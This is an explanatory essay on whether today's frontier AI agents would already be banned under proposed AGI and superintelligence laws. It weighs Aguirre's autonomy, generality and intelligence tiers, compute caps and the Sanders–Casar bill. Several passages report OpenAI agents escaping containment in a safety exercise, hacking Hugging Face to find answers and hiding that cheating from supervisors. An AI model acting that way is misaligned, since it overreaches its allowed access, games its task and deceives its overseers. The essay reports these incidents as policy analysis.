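# Whether today's frontier AI models already fall under a ban on artificial general intelligence

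## What the question asks, and the systems it is asked about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, while superintelligence far exceeds people at essentially all of them. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a forthcoming bill to ban superintelligence (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model the same day, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios, 2026).

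Several other proposals would also outlaw AGI or superintelligence and leave the rest of AI legal. That only works if a definition can separate the two, which raises the question of whether products on sale in December 2026 would already be banned. The term "AGI" has never had one meaning, though the question may seem odd to people who think of AGI as a future technology. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others present systems still lack essential faculties.

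The weaker term "general-purpose AI" is easy to confuse with AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, uses it for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Every major chatbot fits that description. Definitions of AGI usually also require performance comparable with people's, and some require the ability to work without supervision.

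### Models, assistants and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be a word or a piece of one.) To produce writing, software picks a word using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeatedly. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each batch so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. Developers then train the model further on good answers and on tasks with graded results, which turns it from a text predictor into something that follows instructions.

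Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, argues that the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word is special, because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as of grammar, and so the range of things one can ask the model to do becomes open-ended. Developers build the same model to handle both tax forms and poetry. Whether or not this breadth amounts to AGI, it comes with the method, so a ban cannot easily remove it while keeping the rest of what the model does.

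On its own, a language model only produces text. People use it through software that determines how much can happen without them. In a chat assistant, the model answers when asked and the user takes the actions. For example, someone who wants to move a customer database to a new system gets instructions, then has to run the commands, notice what broke and come back with the error message.

An agent takes those actions itself. It can do so because of a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts without changing its weights. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and the format for calling each one. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which might be a command to run or a point on the screen to click. The scaffold executes any tool call, adds the result to the text and runs the model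 again. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer, the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person stops it. In the database example, the scaffold now sends the error message straight back to the model, so nobody needs to be at the keyboard.

Scaffolds also help with jobs too long for a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The usual remedy was to have the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, points out that each summary can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, therefore lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search the old windows. Scaffolds can include restraints as well. Codex has an automatic reviewer that can refuse an action the model proposes, and OpenAI runs separate monitors that stop activity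 they classify as unauthorised.

The scaffold, or harness, can greatly affect how capable a model looks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 66% with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark meant to test reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Forlini calls the first harness "souped-up"; OpenAI says that it changes two settings to better match real-world use and does not specifically target the benchmark. The weights were the same in both cases, so a legal threshold of 90% on such a test would catch or miss Astra depending on the harness. The model matters too, since OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%, far below Astra's score even in the standard harness.

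### Training compute

Some rules avoid the trouble of testing by looking at how much computation went into a model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make it, usually written in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). For a standard language model a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to compute each prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. A model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

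An inspector who knows neither N nor D can come at the same number from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each, the share of that speed in actual use, and the length of the run in seconds. The chip count alone does not settle it. OpenAI's Aidan Clark told reporters that Astra involved the company's largest training run "by far" and its first pretraining on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do this work, as Forlini reports. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that 100,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% of capacity and work for 60 days. The total is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Halve the number of days and the total halves too, with every chip still in place. (The speed, share and duration are made up, so this is no estimate of Astra's training compute.)

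Lawmakers like to measure training compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas capabilities can be tested only once a model exists. Its weakness is that it doesn't capture what happens after training. Whatever accounts for the difference between 66% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 added no operations to Astra's training.

### What the strongest public systems do

The strongest publicly available systems in December 2026 include Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. People buy them mainly for work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before release, Anthropic's new models settled two unsolved questions about black holes, produced original designs for three electronic devices that worked, and took 30 hours to formalise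 the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. It also reports that they helped Anthropic's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The engineers may have directed much of that work, which matters if a definition of artificial general intelligence includes autonomy.

OpenAI's models also do both routine and remarkable work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can take over jobs such as filling out online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, where the best earlier bound was 240. Axios describes demonstrations in which it laid out a printed circuit board, drafted a tax return from a wage statement, and booked a tennis court while it worked on other things.

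Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, for less than a third of the cost. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to outsiders that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy linking safeguards to capabilities. It meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Axios explains as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

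These systems still fail often, and sometimes in silly ways. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, so a gain of 5.2 points still leaves about a third of the marks unearned. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol complained of unproductive loops, tasks declared finished too soon and confusing replies. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but conceded that the user experience could be better.

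Three kinds of system make good test cases for a definition. The first is a plain chat assistant, meaning a current model that answers questions in a chat window without tools. This case is slightly artificial, since many chat products can now search the web or run code, but it isolates what a model contributes when a person takes every action. The second is a current agent, such as GPT-6.2 Astra working in Codex or Claude Fable 5.2 in a comparable scaffold. The third is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 could already discuss law, write code and pass school examinations. Hobbyists wrapped it in scaffolds within weeks, but the resulting agents tended to get stuck. A definition that covers GPT-4 also covers nearly every leading assistant released since, while one that excludes Claude Fable 5.2 running as an agent covers only systems that the public cannot yet buy.

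### Why it matters which systems a ban covers

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg (DoNews, 2026, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). If a definition of AGI already covers ChatGPT, legislators have to remove it from the market, exempt it or rewrite the definition. Removing it would take a useful tool away from all those people, which conflicts with the promise to leave useful AI legal. Exempting existing products would let some companies keep selling what the law forbids their competitors to build, and someone would have to decide whether each update still counts as the exempt product. Rewriting the definition would mean raising its threshold, with the risk that it would no longer cover the systems that worried people in the first place.

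The numbers would be smaller if the definition covered only agents. Rojas reports that OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra available in Codex and ChatGPT Work, its product for professional tasks, to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers. If a ban covered these agents but not the ordinary chat window, the number directly affected would be closer to the 100 million than to the 1.2 billion. The ban would also remove much of what businesses are paying for.

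A definition can also be too narrow. Axios reports in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites the escape as one reason for the bill and adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A ban that excluded these agents would not cover the systems whose behaviour its sponsors cite, and it might not cover their successors either.

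Someone who prefers a high bar can reply that these agents should fall outside the ban. Superintelligence is supposed to mean something far beyond them, OpenAI did eventually discover the breach, and licensing or computer-crime law could deal with them while the ban is reserved for more dangerous systems. That seems a fair reply as long as the gap between present and prohibited systems is wide and somebody can measure it. If the gap is narrow, a developer could cross it with an ordinary upgrade and find out only afterwards.

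Whether a ban covers today's systems depends on four things, the first of which is its wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is close to what others call AGI, and a much lower bar than AI that "far exceeds" human performance.

The answer also depends on how general, competent and autonomous a system is. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, combines these three properties in an influential test. A system can be strong in one and weak in another. Musser gives the example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow.

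Reliability complicates all of these judgements. If an agent completes a week's work on one attempt but gets stuck repeating the same steps on the next, a definition has to specify how often the agent can fail and still count as able to do the job.

The law also has to specify whether it applies to the model or the product. A developer can pay to use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's programming interface and build either a chat window that only answers questions or an agent that changes a company's software overnight. Both products run on the same model, with the same weights and training compute.

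## Aguirre's test of autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence but let companies keep building almost every other kind of AI. The essay came out in March 2025, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was new. Most of it argues for stopping the development of AGI and superintelligence, and one chapter and four appendixes set out the rules. Appendix A explains how to count computation, B sketches how a limit on it could take effect, C covers liability, and D sorts AI systems into tiers of risk.

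Aguirre dislikes the phrase "human-level AI". People differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, so there is no single human level. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and AI can be far ahead of people at arithmetic and well behind them at creative problem-solving. He therefore takes AGI to stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks).

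### Why the danger lies in the overlap

Each property removes a different restraint. A chess program may make unpredictable moves, but it only plays chess, so people know roughly what can go wrong. A general system is not limited to one task, and Aguirre notes that GPT-4 had many abilities that OpenAI had neither predicted nor intended. An autonomous system acts without waiting for a person to decide whether to act on its output. Competence determines how much good or harm those actions can do.

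Only humans currently combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and Aguirre thinks this combination is what makes people so effective. Software with the same combination could replace people outright. The problem is easier to manage if a system lacks one of the three. A trustworthy personal assistant can be general and autonomous with only modest intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a question-answering system can be general and highly intelligent but passive. Aguirre would keep all of these legal.

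Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" in *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to build instead. The category includes general systems at human but not superhuman level, as long as people keep meaningful control of them. If a tool acts autonomously, Aguirre would require its developer to guarantee the limits on what it can do, which means giving a probability of failure and justifying that figure. Engineers already publish such figures for other safety-critical machines.

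Aguirre concedes that some dangerous systems fall outside the overlap of the three properties. He would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. He also admits that the properties are hard to separate, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. A developer may find it hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily turn into an agent. One example is a chat assistant built on a current model, which developers can easily turn into an agent.

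### Why Aguirre avoids a hard line for AGI

Aguirre distinguishes AI that governments should prohibit from AI they should manage. A prohibition needs a clear definition and a practical way to check compliance, and he reserves it mainly for superintelligence. For AGI, he writes, "Hard lines and definitions here are more difficult". Intelligence that is both artificial and general already exists, and no available definition will get everyone to agree on whether AGI has arrived. A limit on computation doesn't solve this, because compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. Unless the limit were quite low, it probably wouldn't stop an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society.

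He turns to liability instead. Normally, someone harmed by a product has to show that the company was at fault. Under Appendix C, creating or operating a system that is highly general, capable and autonomous would count as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that also covers explosives, and the developer would have to pay for harm even without fault. Every company that shared responsibility would be liable, and the companies would have to settle among themselves who owed what. Executives and board members would face personal liability for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could order a project to halt. Aguirre hopes these penalties will keep companies from building full AGI until they can make it trustworthy. He also wants a measure that can be put in place quickly, and the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to get from proposal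 to taking effect.

A developer can escape strict liability through any one of several safe harbors:

- The model's compute is below a threshold, which Aguirre would set at least ten times lower than his caps.
- The AI is weak, meaning roughly below expert level at the tasks for which the developer intends it.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.
- It is passive, which means that even after modest modification it has very little ability to act or to carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement.
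- The developer can prove it safe, or can show that the expected harm is negligible.

For most of these, the developer has to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and an agency or accredited auditor has to approve it. The compute safe harbor is much easier to claim, because the developer only needs credible estimates of the training compute and of the fastest rate at which the model will run.

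### What counts as "strong"

Appendix D turns the three properties into tests that a regulator could apply, with examples of systems that pass and fail.

A system has strong autonomy if it performs, or "can easily be made to" perform, many-step tasks or complex actions of real-world relevance without significant human oversight or intervention. Self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots meet this definition, but GPT-4 and image classifiers do not.

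A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope of application, performs tasks nobody deliberately trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 passes, as does MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games without being given the rules. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, fails, as do self-driving vehicles and image generators.

A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and o3 meet the standard for strong intelligence, while GPT-4 and Apple's voice assistant Siri do not.

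These standards are low. If a trading bot is strongly autonomous, then autonomy requires only that nobody supervises each trade, not long-range planning or goals of the system's own. It is also surprising that MuZero counts as general, since it only plays games. Aguirre counts o3 as strong in intelligence, although elsewhere in the essay he describes it as "possibly" competitive with experts, "at least for mathematics, programming, and some hard sciences". He apparently considers these three fields, where answers are easy to check, a broad range.

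GPT-4 is the only system that Aguirre rates on all three scales, and he rates it strong only in generality. He does not classify o3's autonomy or generality, though a model of that kind can hardly be less general than GPT-4.

The number of strong properties then determines the tier:

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
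| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case, with government approval |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Safety case that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, independent audits, and approval in each country of use |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The authority's approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, plus requirements such as controllability, alignment with human values and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
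| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Forbidden until countries agree to lift the cap | Forbidden until countries agree to lift the cap |

GPT-4 therefore belongs in RT-1, and MuZero in at least RT-2. The word "also" in the last row leaves it unclear whether the prohibition covers only systems already strong in all three properties or any model above the caps. The main text of the essay supports the broader reading, because Aguirre wants the caps to apply to any AI model's output. On either reading, Appendix D allows a system that is strong in all three properties but below both caps, if it has a licence.

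### Two bars for AGI

Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre uses "AGI" for something far more demanding. "Full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, acquires new skills, and transfers what it learns to new domains. It needs no help or oversight and could run a company. Aguirre points out that no human has this kind of intelligence. He asks the reader to imagine the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they know of, combined into one tireless worker who speaks 100 languages. His table of terms lists "No current examples" for full AGI.

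Suppose an agent has the breadth of GPT-4 and the expertise of o3, and can complete long software projects unsupervised. It can't run a company, and it is very bad at some tasks that any competent manager finds easy. It is nowhere near full AGI, but it belongs in RT-3 because it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Confusingly, Aguirre uses the unqualified word "AGI" in the RT-3 row of his table.

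*Keep the Future Human* proposes banning full AGI and requiring prior approval for systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Such systems may already exist. Someone who says that the proposal would ban AGI, and that AGI is already here, may be using the higher threshold for the first claim and the lower one for the second.

Aguirre describes his package as a prohibition on full AGI, yet Appendix D has no row for it. A full AGI that stayed under the caps would also fall into RT-3, and its developer could in principle apply for a licence. The prohibition therefore has to come from the licence conditions. Aguirre presumably expects no developer of full AGI to meet them, since he believes nobody could control such a system. But the same conditions apply to much weaker agents in RT-3, so if no developer can yet guarantee that a model is controllable and aligned with human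 values, the tier is in practice a ban on everything in it. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that this guarantee would be hard to give.

### Ten times below the cap

The compute caps are supposed to be the firm part of the scheme. In Appendix B, Aguirre imagines the US government asking companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, a limit he chose because it was more than any AI system trained by March 2025 had used. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP, and large clusters of AI chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could lower or raise the limits.

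Twenty-one months later, at least one company's leading models were still well below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's internal measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to an OpenAI proposal for common limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records.

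By the usual approximation, training a model with 300 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits Kaplan's description. The weight and token counts are invented because Anthropic has not published the real ones. If a regulator found this model strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, it would go into RT-3, but the training cap would not apply until Anthropic used about eleven times as much compute.

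The model may qualify for the compute safe harbor. Appendix C puts the threshold at least ten times below the caps, which means 10^26 FLOP or less. If legislators chose 10^26 and the model ran slowly enough, Anthropic could avoid strict liability for a highly general, capable and autonomous system by submitting two estimates. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would exclude the model. Even with the safe harbor, Anthropic would need the approvals in Appendix D.

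Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, or better methods that get more capability out of each operation. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. If he is right, the training cap could remain in force for years without stopping any developer.

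Aguirre cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition had fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, and warns that a fixed limit would soon stop being useful if the same held for the most capable AI. At that rate, the capability that took 10^27 FLOP in March 2025 would take about 2 × 10^26 in December 2026. Even if an agency lowered the cap at this rate, most of that year's Claude models would still fall below it.

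The cap could be lower, but not by much. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Aguirre uses. Most 2026 Claude models therefore used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, a 2023 chatbot that is strong in only one of the three properties, and 机器之心 reports that many used far less than 10^26. A cap of 10^25 would outlaw GPT-4 as well. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 in rules for large developers, but those rules impose safety duties, so covering an old chatbot is a much smaller problem there than it would be in a ban.

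Kaplan said "most", which leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that the company's next big model will take about 1.5 × 10^27, which would put it over Aguirre's cap. These are an outsider's guesses. Kaplan's disclosure also covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI's models could be in a different position.

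### Compute inherited from other models

Anthropic's figure may leave out operations that Aguirre would count. Developers usually report the compute used to train one model. Appendix A defines training compute through a "compute causal graph", the set of all digital computations whose results could have changed the model. That includes preparing the data and training any other model whose output went into the data. If that other model learned from a third, the third counts too. The chain ends only where a person has made a significant change to the material.

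Distillation shows the difference. It means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, and it can produce a cheap model with much of the teacher's ability. Aguirre counts both:

total = student's training + teacher's training + generating the data

Suppose training the student takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and training the teacher took 3 × 10^26. The teacher has 500 billion weights and generates 10 trillion tokens of text for the student. At about two operations per weight per token, that adds 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 3.9 × 10^26. A developer could truthfully say that it trained the student with less than 10^26 operations, but Aguirre's count is almost five times the compute used to train the student alone. The student therefore loses the compute safe harbor. It is still well below the cap, and would exceed it only if training the teacher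 had taken more than about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

Something like this may have happened. Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 might have been trained partly by distillation from Mythos 5, and uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for a model of Fable's size, though both are guesses.

According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning, the later training on graded tasks. Kaplan also says that a great deal of compute still goes into experiments and synthetic data, which is training material written by AI. Appendix A would count the compute used for synthetic data, but not for trial models that people rejected. Aguirre makes that exception only for human judgement, so the failed trials might count if an AI system ran the experiments and chose which model to keep.

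Applied strictly, the method could produce absurd totals. Web text now includes a lot of unedited chatbot output. If a new model trained on a single page written by GPT-4, and that page could have changed the model even slightly, all 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4 would count toward the new model's total. An auditor would need a rule for ignoring small contributions. Aguirre doesn't supply one, but he does call for a standards body to work out the details.

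### The cap on operation

The other cap limits how fast a system computes while it is running. In a footnote Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 100 of its newer B200s, so the rest follows by multiplication:

| Threshold | Training (FLOP) | Operation (FLOP per second) | Chips at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must report compute | 10^25 | 10^18 | 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s |
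| Highest possible limit for the compute safe harbor | 10^26 | 10^19 | 10,000 H100s or 1,000 B200s |
| Cap | 10^27 | 10^20 | 100,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s |

Aguirre put the price of 100 B200s at about $5 million, so a cluster at the cap would cost about $500 million. The chip counts are very rough. He notes that the speed of AI hardware can vary tenfold with arithmetic precision, and he wants to standardise on 16-bit numbers. If his B200 figure assumes a precision lower than 16-bit, the cap would allow more B200s.

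Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person. The cap would then allow 10,000 to 100,000 such models to work together at human speed. By the same estimate, the thousand or so OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would have used at most about 10^19 FLOP per second, a tenth of the cap.

Models that reason at length need far more computation. Aguirre thinks o3 probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in an early version of the ARC-AGI test. A competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds, so to keep pace o3 would have to run at about 10^20 FLOP per second, and a single copy would reach the cap. If o3 ran more slowly, it would stay under the cap and could legally solve the same puzzles.

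The cap also depends on what counts as one system. Appendix A defines the rate as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the previous one. Two strangers' conversations with ChatGPT have no effect on each other, so under this definition their compute shouldn't be added together. But Aguirre also offers a shortcut, which is to use the total speed of the cluster that runs the model. A company with a billion users might well need more than 100,000 H100s to serve them, so the shortcut could prohibit a chat assistant because of how many people use it.

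The main text and the appendix also treat long jobs differently. In the main text, Aguirre caps all the compute behind an output, including the compute used to run the model, but the RT-4 row in the appendix mentions only training. Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP to train and then works on one problem at just under 10^20 FLOP per second. Its total would reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP after about 104 days. It would then have to stop under the main text's version but could continue under the appendix's.

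### Applying the test to newer models

The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, listed the same chapters and appendixes in July 2026 and announced no revised edition. In June 2026, the site's *Executive summary* carried a banner for a newer essay by Aguirre, *Control Inversion*, which argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it. The summary still used its 2025 description of current AI as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. Neither page classifies any model newer than o3.

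Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong in generality and o3 as strong in intelligence, so the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are almost certainly strong in both. Only their autonomy is unsettled. Aguirre gives no minimum number of steps, length of task or success rate, so a regulator would have to decide how much human oversight is "significant".

An agent goes into RT-3 if it passes the autonomy test and otherwise into RT-2, together with the plain chat assistant. Appendix D still requires audits and an approved safety case before anyone can deploy an RT-2 system. If the appendix had been law in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed government approval to offer their best models even in an ordinary chat window.

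## How bills and treaty drafts define the prohibited AI

Aguirre's tiers would require licences for the best current systems. Most of the texts below impose outright bans, so their exact wording matters more. A definition that uses "match" covers more systems than one that uses "exceed", and a list of criteria joined by "or" covers far more than the same list joined by "and".

### Matching people or beating them

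Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, almost three weeks after announcing it. Their earlier summary contained two definitions of superintelligence, and a system had to meet only one. The first covered AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition requires generality and competence but not autonomy, the third property in Aguirre's test, so a plain chat assistant could qualify.

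Today's chat assistants qualify on a plain reading of this definition. They can translate, program, explain a contract and work through a physics problem at least as well as most adults, and the summary does not specify a comparison with experts. Even GPT-4 might qualify if the comparison is with an ordinary person.

The bill itself sets a higher bar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes its text as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Two other accounts from the day the bill was introduced, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), also use "exceeds". Matching human performance is no longer enough, and "most" has replaced "a broad range".

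Suppose an assessor divides cognitive work into 100 equally important tasks, and a model beats the human comparison group at 40 of them, ties at 25 and does worse at 35. The summary's definition covers this model because it matches or exceeds people at 65 tasks, which is surely a broad range, but the bill's definition does not, because the model exceeds people at only 40.

The sponsors may have intended the higher threshold from the start. The press release that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office issued with the summary described systems that "surpass human intelligence", so the two documents were inconsistent.

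Whether current AI systems exceed people at most tasks depends on which people and which tasks. A current model might well outperform a random adult on most written tasks, but it probably would not outperform specialists in their own fields. GPT-6.2 Astra still misses about a third of the marks on Agents' Last Exam. One could therefore argue that every system on sale is legal under the main definition.

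The second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It does not mention breadth or human performance, so a narrow system could in principle meet it. It does imply considerable autonomy, because the system must carry out the plan as well as draft it. No current system is known to have this ability. The summary also included "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment, which is a much lower bar than overthrowing it. A large automated disinformation campaign might qualify.

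Discussing superintelligence in an interview that ABC News carried, Sanders asked whether people really want a system that, once smarter than human beings, "could act independently of human control". The bill's main definition doesn't require such independence, so a system that beat every human at every task would be illegal even if it only answered questions.

### A single trait is enough

The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that the bill lists six of these and that one is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and the ban on deployment includes use inside the developer's own company.

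The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, but Reason and Roll Call describe the traits as grounds for a ban.

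This part of the bill is much more likely to cover products that people already use. A current agent could qualify in several ways:

- **Hacking.** The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders adds that Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged similar incidents with their own systems.
- **Deception.** Axios reports that the escaped agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.
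- **AI research.** GPT-6.2 Astra meets OpenAI's own "High" threshold for self-improvement. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

A chat assistant without tools cannot break into a computer, but it may have other traits on the list. It can help design a weapon or speed up AI research by giving good answers to someone who does the rest. The deception trait is even easier to meet. GPT-4 could write a convincing scam email in 2023, and if that counts as a capacity to deceive humans, the bill covers nearly every chatbot since. A court might well read the trait more narrowly, as deceiving people without being told to. Under that reading, the escaped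 agents would have the trait, but GPT-4's scam email would not show whether GPT-4 did.

A system can have these traits without being general. A narrow program that designs proteins could be illegal if it gave real help to someone making a biological weapon. Casar told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, and some of the tools he has in mind may be programs of this kind.

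Reason's best evidence is the sponsors' announcement, when they introduced the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list. Schlangen concedes that people could argue over whether doubling the speed is a "great" acceleration, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier. If the sponsors are right about present models and the text means what it seems to, the frontier models of December 2026 are already illegal under the bill.

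One decent reply is that automating "the process" of AI research may mean automating all of it, from choosing a question to deciding what to build next, and people at the AI companies still do some of this. Another is that the rest of the bill sets up charters and safety rules for advanced AI. If every advanced model had a forbidden trait, there would be almost nothing left to charter. Courts usually try to avoid a reading that leaves part of a law without effect, so a judge might interpret each trait narrowly enough to allow some frontier models.

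Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is compatible with Reason's argument, since a spam filter or a small translation model would stay legal even if Claude Fable 5.2 did not. The summary by Sanders and Casar is more favorable to developers, because it says the new agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities" and would require destruction only for superintelligence itself. Perhaps a company could keep its model by removing the prohibited capability. The ability to do AI research would be hard to remove, because that research consists largely of programming and data analysis, which many customers buy these models to do.

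### The pause and the penalties

The bill's temporary pause, which is separate from its permanent bans, covers AI systems based on training compute alone. Stan reports that the pause applies to advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

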